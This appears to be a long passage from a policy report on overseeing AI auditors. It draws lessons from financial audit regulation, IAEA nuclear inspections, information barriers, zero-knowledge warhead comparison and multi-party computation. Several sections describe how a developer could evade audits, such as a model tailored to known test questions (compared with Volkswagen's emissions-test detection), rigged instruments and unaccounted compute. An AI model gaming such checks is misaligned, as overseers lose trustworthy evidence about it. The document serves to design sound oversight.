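The evidence for other reforms is more mixed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit partners to rotate, but not audit firms. It also required what is now the Government Accountability Office to study firm rotation. In the office's 2003 survey, about 79% of large audit firms and large companies thought that changing firms raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years, though most respondents had an interest in keeping the existing system.

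By then, Italy had for decades required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year but charged 16% less, and later recovered the discount through higher fees. The quality of accounts was lower in the first three years than later on. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) also studied Italy and found that auditors became stricter in the last three years before they had to leave, perhaps to protect themselves against criticism from their successor. This is compatible with the lower quality in the first three years, when a new auditor knows too little about the company.

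Rotating individual auditors appears to have some of the same benefit as rotating firms, at a lower cost. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on the corrections auditors demand before accounts are published. Auditors demanded corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. This favours keeping an AI audit firm and replacing some of its staff.

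In the United States, political opposition ended the push for mandatory firm rotation. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring it, and the PCAOB dropped the idea. The European Union made rotation mandatory in 2014. A firm there may audit the same company for at most ten years, which member states may extend to 24 if two firms audit together. South Korea's rule is closer to what Gujarat did, because a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept one chosen by the regulator for the next three.

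France requires companies that publish group accounts to have two separate audit firms, which divide the work, review each other's part and sign one opinion. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, compared 468 listed French companies. Accounts were more cautious where one of the two auditors was a large international firm, and more cautious still where both were. This is better evidence about large firms than about joint audits, because every company in the sample had two auditors.

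Denmark allows a better comparison, because it ended its joint-audit rule in 2005. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found that joint audits had cost more and that abnormal accruals did not differ between joint and single audits. In Sweden, where joint audits are voluntary, Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues (2012) found that companies with two auditors had more cautious accounts and better credit ratings. But companies that choose to pay for a second auditor may already be more careful than others.

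In theory, a second auditor can even make an audit worse. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, modelled a large and a small firm sharing an audit and showed that the weaker one may rely on the other's effort. The Danish result is a reason not to assume that two AI auditors will catch more than one when they split the tests between them. That reason doesn't apply to a second team that repeats the first team's tests without seeing its answers.

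Naming the partner responsible for an audit is simple, but its effects are uncertain. The United Kingdom began to require a partner's personal signature in 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found smaller abnormal accruals, more frequent critical audit reports and higher fees afterwards, but the financial crisis could also have made auditors more careful during that period. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no improvement from a similar rule in the Netherlands. The PCAOB has required audit firms to disclose the partner's name since 2017. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared affected audits with others over the same period and found no clear gain in quality. A name is most useful to someone who can look up that person's other audits, and someone who audits AI systems may not complete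 enough audits in a career for a pattern to appear.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

The audit regulator, the PCAOB, has its own source of money, but the SEC supervises it, appoints its five members and can dismiss them at will. The SEC could dismiss them only for serious misconduct until 2010, when the Supreme Court removed that restriction in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision would need 60 votes instead of a simple majority, which in practice ended the attempt (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*). The SEC had set aside up to $100 million for the work, a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending.

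The SEC then replaced four of the PCAOB's five board members (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, EY's American firm (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*, 2026). The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay fell by 52% (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, and a plan through 2030 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

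Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' systems of quality control and to use individual audits mainly to test whether those systems work. He argues that inspectors now judge a whole firm from a few audits that they did not pick at random, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. The criticism is fair, but a judgement about a system is less concrete evidence than a missing bank confirmation in a particular file, and a firm can dispute it more easily. In June the PCAOB also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms have an outside expert assess their quality controls, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports (Corso, 2026). In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

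The 2025 inspection results, published on 13 August 2026, showed serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits examined at the four largest firms, down from 26% in 2022 and 2023 and 20% in 2024. At Ernst & Young the figure fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, analysed the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculated that the earlier trend would have put the four-firm figure for 2025 at 14% or 17%, and that chance alone would produce the overall fall only about once in 14,000 times.

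Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's members or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Audit firms may contest findings in private before publication, and two of the four reports are dated three and nine weeks later than the others, which would fit a long dispute. He acknowledges that this is speculation. The firms had been improving, and a change in which audits the inspectors chose could also lower the rate.

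Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. A falling deficiency rate could mean either that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become lenient, and a fall in reported violations is ambiguous in the same way in Ortner and Chassang's model. An outside team could tell the difference by re-inspecting a random sample of the same audits. The PCAOB has no such check on its work, and a body that oversees AI auditors would need one from the start. It could also publish the number of findings that its leaders removed from inspectors' drafts without revealing any client's secrets.

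### What is different about AI

Financial auditors compare accounts with detailed accounting rules, and PCAOB inspectors compare the auditors' work with detailed auditing standards. Enron exploited such accounting rules, but one of them, the 3% test for Chewco, also made it possible to prove the accounts wrong. AI has few equivalent rules or standards. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors as being at an early stage. An inspector who disagrees with an AI auditor's decision to discount two successful intrusions may have no rule to cite, so even a diligent oversight body could call few audits deficient.

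The small number of clients weakens several of the repairs. An AI auditor with three clients of equal size would depend on each for a third of its income, about 60 times the share of Andersen's income that came from Enron. Inspection results would also mean little. If an oversight body examined five AI audits a year and found one deficient, finding none the next year could easily be luck.

Having few auditors also makes it harder to punish one. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm lost nearly all its business before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Andersen's collapse left four large firms. When KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters later in 2005, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, apparently in part because they did not want to destroy another large firm. A regulator with only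 two or three competent AI auditors could hardly threaten to close one, and in the economic models an auditor stays honest only if it has enough to lose.

Financial audits also cover a year that has ended, and companies can correct the accounts afterwards. Enron restated four years of profits, and a German court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void. Investors had still lost their money, but people could base later decisions on better numbers. Once a thief has copied model weights or an attacker has used a model to shut down a power grid, a corrected report cannot undo the harm. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections in August 2026, and on that timetable inspectors would mostly examine audits of AI models that developers had already changed or replaced.

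Delays of that length would matter less if public officials took part in the audit itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes, including those for company accounts, aircraft and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing where an accident could badly harm outsiders and the evidence was sensitive, though the comparison does not measure how well the audits worked. On that basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's internals, and leave governance audits and black-box tests to supervised private firms. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for the public role. Those officials would see the most dangerous secrets, and AI developers could offer them jobs, as KPMG did with the PCAOB's inspectors.

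## Nuclear inspection: inspectors and instruments that neither side fully trusts

For more than fifty years, nuclear inspectors have handled secrets that rival companies and foreign governments want. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. The inspected country worries that inspectors will steal industrial secrets or spy on its defences, while other countries worry that the inspectors will miss a diversion of nuclear material or keep quiet about it.

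### How the IAEA limits trust in its inspectors

About 180 countries have agreements with the IAEA based on its model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The IAEA employs the inspectors, and its member states pay for them through yearly contributions, whereas AI developers usually hire their own auditors. The IAEA recruits from many countries and usually mixes nationalities in a team, so a government that wanted its own citizen to hide a finding would also need a foreign inspector's cooperation.

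The model agreement forbids the IAEA from sharing what inspectors learn, except with staff who need it and with its 35-state Board of Governors. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a country considers a plant's design especially sensitive, the IAEA has to examine the design documents on the country's premises. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the documents then normally stay at the plant under an IAEA seal, so inspectors cannot take them away and can tell if the plant alters them. AI auditors could seal a developer's test logs in the same way, which would prevent later edits like those KPMG's staff made before inspections.

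Much of an inspector's work is bookkeeping, which leaves less room for a friendly judgement. For each area of a plant, the IAEA calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and has 548 kg at the end, 2 kg are missing. To verify the plant's figures, inspectors can weigh the material themselves, check the calibration of the plant's instruments and obtain duplicates of its samples for separate analysis. An inspector who recorded a false weight would risk being contradicted by the laboratory or the next inspector.

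Material that seems to be missing may be only a measurement error, so the IAEA has to state a margin of error with each figure. In a large plant, this margin can exceed the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error comes to 80 kg.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. The IAEA also uses devices that record movement, radiation and reactor power. As long as these records are unbroken, inspectors do not have to measure everything again.

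Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice, with their names, before visiting a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. They may also make some routine visits unannounced, chosen by random sampling. A country could learn of these visits in advance by making inspectors apply for a visa each time, so the IAEA expects multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. The country can send escorts, provided they do not delay the inspectors.

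The model agreement also limits how much inspection a country has to accept. For plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the maximum number of inspection days starts at a fixed minimum and then rises with the square root of the amount of material, so four times the material allows at most twice the inspection. A similar limit might persuade AI developers to accept frequent visits, but a cheating developer would also know how much scrutiny to expect.

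The 1972 rules had a serious gap, because inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed points in declared plants. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors kept finding its declared material in order. The IAEA cites this failure as a reason for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that its Board approved in 1997. Countries that adopt the protocol declare more of their activities and give inspectors access to more places. The IAEA must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on site. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work. Under "managed access", the country may steer inspectors around secret areas but must still let them answer the question they came with. An AI audit restricted to the models a developer declares would have the same gap as the 1972 rules.

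Inspectors report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which decides whether a country has broken its agreement and can refer it to the UN Security Council. Bribing an inspector therefore helps a cheating country less, but the Board's members have alliances and interests. When the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, only 19 of the 35 members voted in favour, and Russia and China voted against.

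### The right to reject an inspector

The IAEA must give the country each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the country can refuse the inspector or withdraw its consent later. A government may suspect that an inspector works for a foreign intelligence service but be unable to prove it, or unwilling to reveal how it knows. The right to refuse lets it protect its secrets without making its case in public.

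Iran used this right in September 2023 to remove several inspectors it had previously accepted. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that the country had now excluded about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. These inspectors had unique knowledge of enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors and, at higher levels, in bombs. Grossi condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement "formally permitted" it. In November he called it a "very serious blow" to the IAEA's work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

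Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported that Iran's foreign ministry described the removals as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. This explanation concerned those governments' conduct, not the inspectors'. If a country's refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's head can refer the matter to the Board, but the model agreement does not let the Board impose a particular inspector.

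An AI developer with an unlimited veto could likewise exclude the most capable auditors without refusing an audit. An auditor oversight body could let each developer refuse a few auditors without giving reasons and require it to justify any further refusals in confidence. Three unexplained refusals would leave nine of twelve qualified lead auditors to draw from at random, but only two of five. The Additional Protocol also offers a remedy for delay by letting the IAEA treat an inspector as accepted if the country does not object within three months.

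### When inspection serves espionage

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for finding and destroying Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and also provided equipment and flights by American spy planes. Iraq hid weapons and documents from the inspectors, so UNSCOM began intercepting the radio messages of the security services that were moving them. Those services also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were valuable to countries that wanted to overthrow him.

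*U.S. Spied on Iraq Under U.N. Cover, Officials Now Say* (Tim Weiner, New York Times, 1999) reported that American officials had admitted placing spies on the inspection teams. *U.S. Spied on Iraqi Military Via U.N.* (Barton Gellman, Washington Post, 1999) then reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that transmitted pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling UNSCOM. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had pressed inspectors for information outside their mandate, including Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

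These accounts leave little doubt that American intelligence used the inspections. It is less clear how much UNSCOM's leaders knew and whether the information helped the United States and Britain choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus, denied that UNSCOM had spied for any country. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not readmit weapons inspectors until 2002. By then the UN had replaced UNSCOM with a commission that employed its own staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return.

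Governments could misuse AI audits in the same way. A state institute that tests whether a model can break into computer networks will collect working attack methods, and the state's intelligence services might want them. Employing the testers through a separate body and forbidding it to share these methods would help, but the UNSCOM case shows that a government can also hide its own devices in the auditor's equipment.

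Some leaks in Iran's disputes with the IAEA are well documented. In May 2025 two inspectors accidentally took papers about the design of the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna, according to FDD (2025), an American policy institute that summarised the IAEA's reports. The IAEA returned the papers promptly and said the incident had compromised nothing, but in August Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors.

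Secrets also reached the inspected country. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reported that the IAEA said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents some years earlier. A country with such documents may learn what inspectors suspect and prepare for their questions, as KPMG did for its inspections.

The IAEA's confidential reports to its member states also regularly reach the press. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) described the contents of one on 13 November 2026, the same day the agency sent it out. Reporting to many governments makes it harder for the IAEA to bury a finding, but any of those governments can leak the report. A body that oversees AI auditors would face the same problem if it sent full reports to all its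 members.

Iran's more serious accusations remain unproven. On 12 June 2025 Iranian media published documents that they said showed Grossi had worked with Israeli officials since 2016 to shape the IAEA's reports (Shafaq News, *IAEA director-Israel collaboration*, 2025). The Jerusalem Post replied that at least some of them were publicly available records of Grossi's visits. Iran's intelligence minister later alleged that Israel had spied on the IAEA itself, which would make the agency a victim rather than an accomplice (Channel 8, *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*). In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

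That same month, Iran had a more concrete reason to worry about leaks. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran asked the IAEA to keep what the agency knew confidential. Few inspectors could earn that much in a career, so pay alone would not protect secrets this valuable.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to for almost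 a year and a half. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

The IAEA says that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances, but it has offered to take the country's security concerns into account and to return gradually. Iran replied in November 2026 that it could not discuss this while the American president was threatening new attacks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that verifiers can presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption discourages refusals, but it is weak evidence when a country has other reasons to keep inspectors out. An AI developer that shut out its auditor after a real leak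 would also have a plausible excuse.

### Shared inspection

Euratom, the nuclear organisation of the European Union's members, had its own inspectors before the IAEA began comprehensive inspections in Europe. An agreement signed in 1973 lets the IAEA use Euratom's work. According to the treaty text reproduced by Law Insider, the IAEA must still assure the rest of the world that the controls are effective. Since 1992 the two organisations have shared instruments and divided tasks, under the motto "one job, one person", while each draws its own conclusions. This saves money and reduces the number of people who see a plant's secrets. It also risks common-cause failure, because a faulty shared instrument would give both organisations wrong readings.

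Argentina and Brazil had both developed uranium enrichment in secret, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Most of the inspectors work at their own country's nuclear institutions and join ABACC for particular missions. The IAEA inspects the same plants and reaches its own conclusions.

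A rival has a strong reason to look hard for violations, and both countries have something to lose if either starts leaking. But they could also agree to overlook each other's violations, which is a good reason to involve the IAEA. The arrangement also did not remove the need for secrecy. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design from IAEA inspectors. After months of dispute, Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a way to check the uranium going in and out without a full view of the machines.

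AI developers could send engineers to audit each other. These engineers would be experts with little sympathy for the company they were checking, but they would also be the people best able to use what they saw. Reciprocal audits would therefore suit tasks that reveal little, such as repeating a test on a released model, better than tasks that need access to the weights.

### Instruments that answer yes or no

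When nuclear powers agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but a good radiation measurement would reveal how the warhead was built. An information barrier is an instrument that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. Its detector and computer sit inside a closed box that shows a green light if the object passes and a red light if it fails.

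The host, the country that owns the warhead, fears that the box will leak the measurements by storing or transmitting them. The inspector fears that a hidden switch could turn the light green whatever the container holds. Neither side can therefore trust a box supplied by the other. The inspector also cannot take the box home to examine it after the test, because it may still contain secret measurements.

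One answer is for both sides to design the box together, agree on every component and keep it as simple as possible. They then build several copies, and the inspector randomly picks one for the test and others to take apart. The copies that are taken apart never go near a warhead.

Suppose the host supplies ten boxes, one of them rigged, and the inspector uses one in the test and dismantles five others. The rigged box has a 10% chance of being used and a 50% chance of being dismantled. Rigging more boxes doesn't help the host, because the chance that the inspector uses a rigged box without finding another falls to 9% with two rigged boxes and 5% with three. But if the inspector dismantles only one box, a host that rigs five has a 28% chance of succeeding.

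These figures assume that an inspector who takes apart a rigged box will notice the tampering. If all ten boxes contain the same invisibly flawed chip, choosing among them at random doesn't help. To address this problem, *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around a 1970s processor. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, which an inspector can examine under a microscope, and its makers had no reason to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. Modern AI chips have tens of billions of transistors, and no 1970s processor could run a large AI model.

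Governments have worked on such instruments since the 1990s. In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. They settled on three questions for the box to answer:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Does the mixture of plutonium isotopes (atoms of different weights) match weapons material?
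- Does the mass exceed an agreed minimum?

Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the two countries never put the system into use. Even if such a box worked perfectly, it could not distinguish a warhead from a lump of weapons-grade plutonium, because both would pass its test.

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections without learning anything that would help it build them. In their first large exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power, the British playing the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt standing in for a warhead. The two countries also designed an information barrier together. The project showed that a nuclear power and a country without nuclear weapons could agree on procedures and build an instrument, but it did not fully solve the problem of proving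 that the instrument's electronics worked as claimed. The project also involved no real warhead to hide or treaty to break.

An AI auditor could use an information barrier to answer a yes-or-no question agreed in advance, such as whether a model exceeds a fixed score on a secret test. The method works less well for finding unknown dangers, because a tester who sees only a red or green light cannot tell when the model nearly succeeded and a better hint is worth trying.

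### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

An information barrier records secrets and then hides them, so it always contains secrets worth stealing. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a test that never records the secret. The idea comes from computing, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the warhead test, the inspector learns only whether a warhead matches a reference warhead, which the inspector could pick at random from a deployed missile.

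A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel in which neutrons leave small bubbles. The number of bubbles depends on the materials in the neutrons' path, so the raw counts would reveal the design. Before the test, the host secretly adds just enough bubbles to each detector that a genuine warhead will bring them all to the same total. The following numbers are invented.

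| Detector | Bubbles the host adds beforehand | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
| B | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| C | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles, and the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's design. With the fake, detector A shows 120 too many. Counts of this size vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so an excess of 120 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

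The chance variation could reveal a secret. If the host always put exactly 700 bubbles into detector A, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, with a standard deviation of about 17. After enough repetitions, the inspector could estimate the 300 from this smaller variation. The host therefore lets the starting number vary at random around 700, so that the total varies as much as any ordinary count of 1,000.

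A dishonest host could prepare one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. The host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, about 3% over five rounds and 0.1% over ten.

Glaser and colleagues simulated the method on a test object without nuclear material, and removing or replacing some of its tungsten produced totals that stood out. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built the system and described it in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). They fired neutrons at patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. The preloaded detectors all showed the same total, within expected chance variation, when two patterns matched, and different totals when they didn't. The detectors contained no electronics that either side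 could have rigged.

The experiment demonstrated the physics with simple objects, but it didn't use a warhead and nobody was trying to cheat. The method also depends on the reference warhead being genuine. If the host passes off a fake as the reference, identical fakes will match it.

Comparing two AI models is easier, because a computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of each file, and any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. An auditor could compare fingerprints to check that customers get the model it tested, without receiving the weights, but the developer's own machines would have to produce the fingerprints. A match would also show only that the two models are identical, not that the auditor judged the tested one correctly.

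### What does not carry over to AI

Nuclear accounting works because uranium has mass and can be in only one place at a time. If somebody removes 10 kg from a store, the store is 10 kg lighter. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who compared the opening and closing stock would find nothing missing. A seal on the server cabinet would not help if the thief copied the weights over the network. There is also no safe amount to lose, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can then make more, whereas a country needs many kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

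AI inspectors could count computer chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors do this at data centres and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. The paper also describes a way to account for computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the developer can account for 6.9 million of them, inspectors have to decide whether the unexplained 300,000 would be enough for a forbidden training run.

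This figure resembles the IAEA's material unaccounted for, but its meaning changes over time because better algorithms let developers train a model of a given ability with less computing power, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no comparable instrument for computing time. They could repeat part of the declared work to check it, but this requires computers that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues describe other checks, from devices that monitor data-centre networks to interviews with staff, and conclude that the technical ones can probably be evaded until research makes substantial progress.

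Counting chips would mainly help reveal hidden training. It would do little against leaks, because copying the weights takes almost no computing time and the thief can run them on chips that no inspector has counted. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving the data centre. The IAEA can discover a theft of uranium at its next inspection and may still have time to act before the thief builds a bomb, but a thief can start using stolen weights within hours.

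## Multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs

Splitting the key to a model's weights among auditors protects the weights only until someone unlocks them to run a test. Multi-party computation lets several parties run the test together while the weights stay split. It mainly guards against leaks, since no outsider holds the whole model. A zero-knowledge proof, which mainly guards against collusion, lets the developer run the test alone and then prove the score to anyone. Neither method establishes that the developer supplied the right model. Multi-party computation is still far too slow for the largest models, while zero-knowledge proofs are approaching a usable speed for some tests.

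### Hiding a number in a line

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of secret sharing in 1979 that needs only school algebra. Suppose that one of a model's weights is the number 7, and the developer wants to split it among three parties so that any two can recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts, so 19 becomes 2. The developer picks a random number from 0 to 16, in this case 3, and forms the line

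7 + 3x.

Party 1 receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 10. Party 2 receives the value at x = 2, which is 13, and party 3 receives the value at x = 3, which is 16.

Together, parties 1 and 2 can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so at x = 0 it is at 10 − 3 = 7. Party 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the developer's random number would have been 10, and if the secret were 1, it would have been 9. Every possible secret fits exactly one random number, and the developer was equally likely to pick any of them, so party 1 can't learn anything about the secret from its share, however much computing power it has. To require three parties instead of two, the developer would add a random x² term, which turns the line into a curve.

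The parties can also calculate with numbers they cannot see. Suppose the auditor takes the number 5 from a test question, hides it in the line 5 + 4x and hands out the shares.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 7 + 3x | 10 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| Test question, 5 + 4x | 9 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Shares added | 2 | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| Shares multiplied | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 (the remainder of 35) |

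To compute the sum, each party adds its own two shares without talking to the others. The results lie on the line 12 + 7x, so any two parties can recover 12 without seeing the 7 or the 5.

Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a curve, and it takes all three shares to find where that curve starts. Here the calculation is 3 × 5 − 3 × 16 + 0 = −33, which is 1 modulo 17. Before the next multiplication, the parties have to exchange messages that turn the curve back into a line, or they would soon need more shares than there are parties. Real systems use a much larger modulus, so that a result like 35 doesn't wrap around to 1.

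A model with 7 billion weights performs billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. The parties can bundle many multiplications into one message, but the model also uses functions such as exponentials, each of which takes several rounds of messages. The network between the parties therefore often limits the speed.

### Keeping both the weights and the questions secret

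Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from developers. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that auditors usually test a model through an API on the developer's own servers. The developer can record every question, and the auditor has to rely on the developer's promise not to. They compare a developer that tailors its model to known questions with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test.

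Multi-party computation can hide the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer at the same time. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, describe a system in which three parties run a language model on shares. PUMA splits each secret into three random numbers that add up to it and gives each party two of the three. The effect is the same as with the line, because two parties can recover the secret and one alone learns nothing. An audit could use such a system in four steps:

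1. The developer splits the weights and sends each party its shares.
2. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the correct answers.
3. The parties run the model layer by layer, and everything they compute stays in shares.
4. The parties compare the model's answers with the correct ones, still in shares, and reveal only the total score.

PUMA returns the model's output to whoever asked the question, so the marking in the last step would have to be added. The developer and the auditor could be two of the three parties, but the third would then be a tempting target, because it could give the developer the questions or the auditor the weights.

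Three outside organisations would be safer. If each has an independent 0.05 chance of leaking, as in the earlier examples, the chance that at least two leak is about 0.007. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that at least three leak is 0.0012. A shared cloud provider would again raise these chances.

### How many parties may cheat

Cryptographers distinguish between parties that snoop and parties that deviate. A snooping party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A deviating party sends false messages, which can corrupt the score as well as expose secrets. PUMA is secure against one snooping party but offers no guarantee if a party deviates, which is typical of the field. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models privately.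 Of these, 55 assume parties only snoop, four can handle parties that deviate, and the assumption is unclear for the other three. A bribed auditor has no reason to follow the protocol, so most of these systems make the wrong assumption for an audit.

Suppose party 2 deviates by reporting 14 instead of 13. If only parties 1 and 2 combine their shares, they recover 6 instead of 7, and party 1 does not notice the error. If all three parties compare shares, they find that 10, 14 and 16 are not on one line, so someone has lied. They cannot tell who, because any two of the points are on a line and the third could be the false one. Correcting one false share takes four parties. The fourth party's share would be 2. Since 10, 16 and 2 are on one line and 14 is not, the parties can tell that party 2 lied.

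In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson proved that parties with private connections to each other can compute anything correctly and secretly if fewer than a third of them cheat, however much computing power the cheaters have. David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård proved this independently the same year. In 1989 Tal Rabin and Ben-Or raised the limit to just under half, with a tiny chance of error, for parties that also have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everybody receives the same message.

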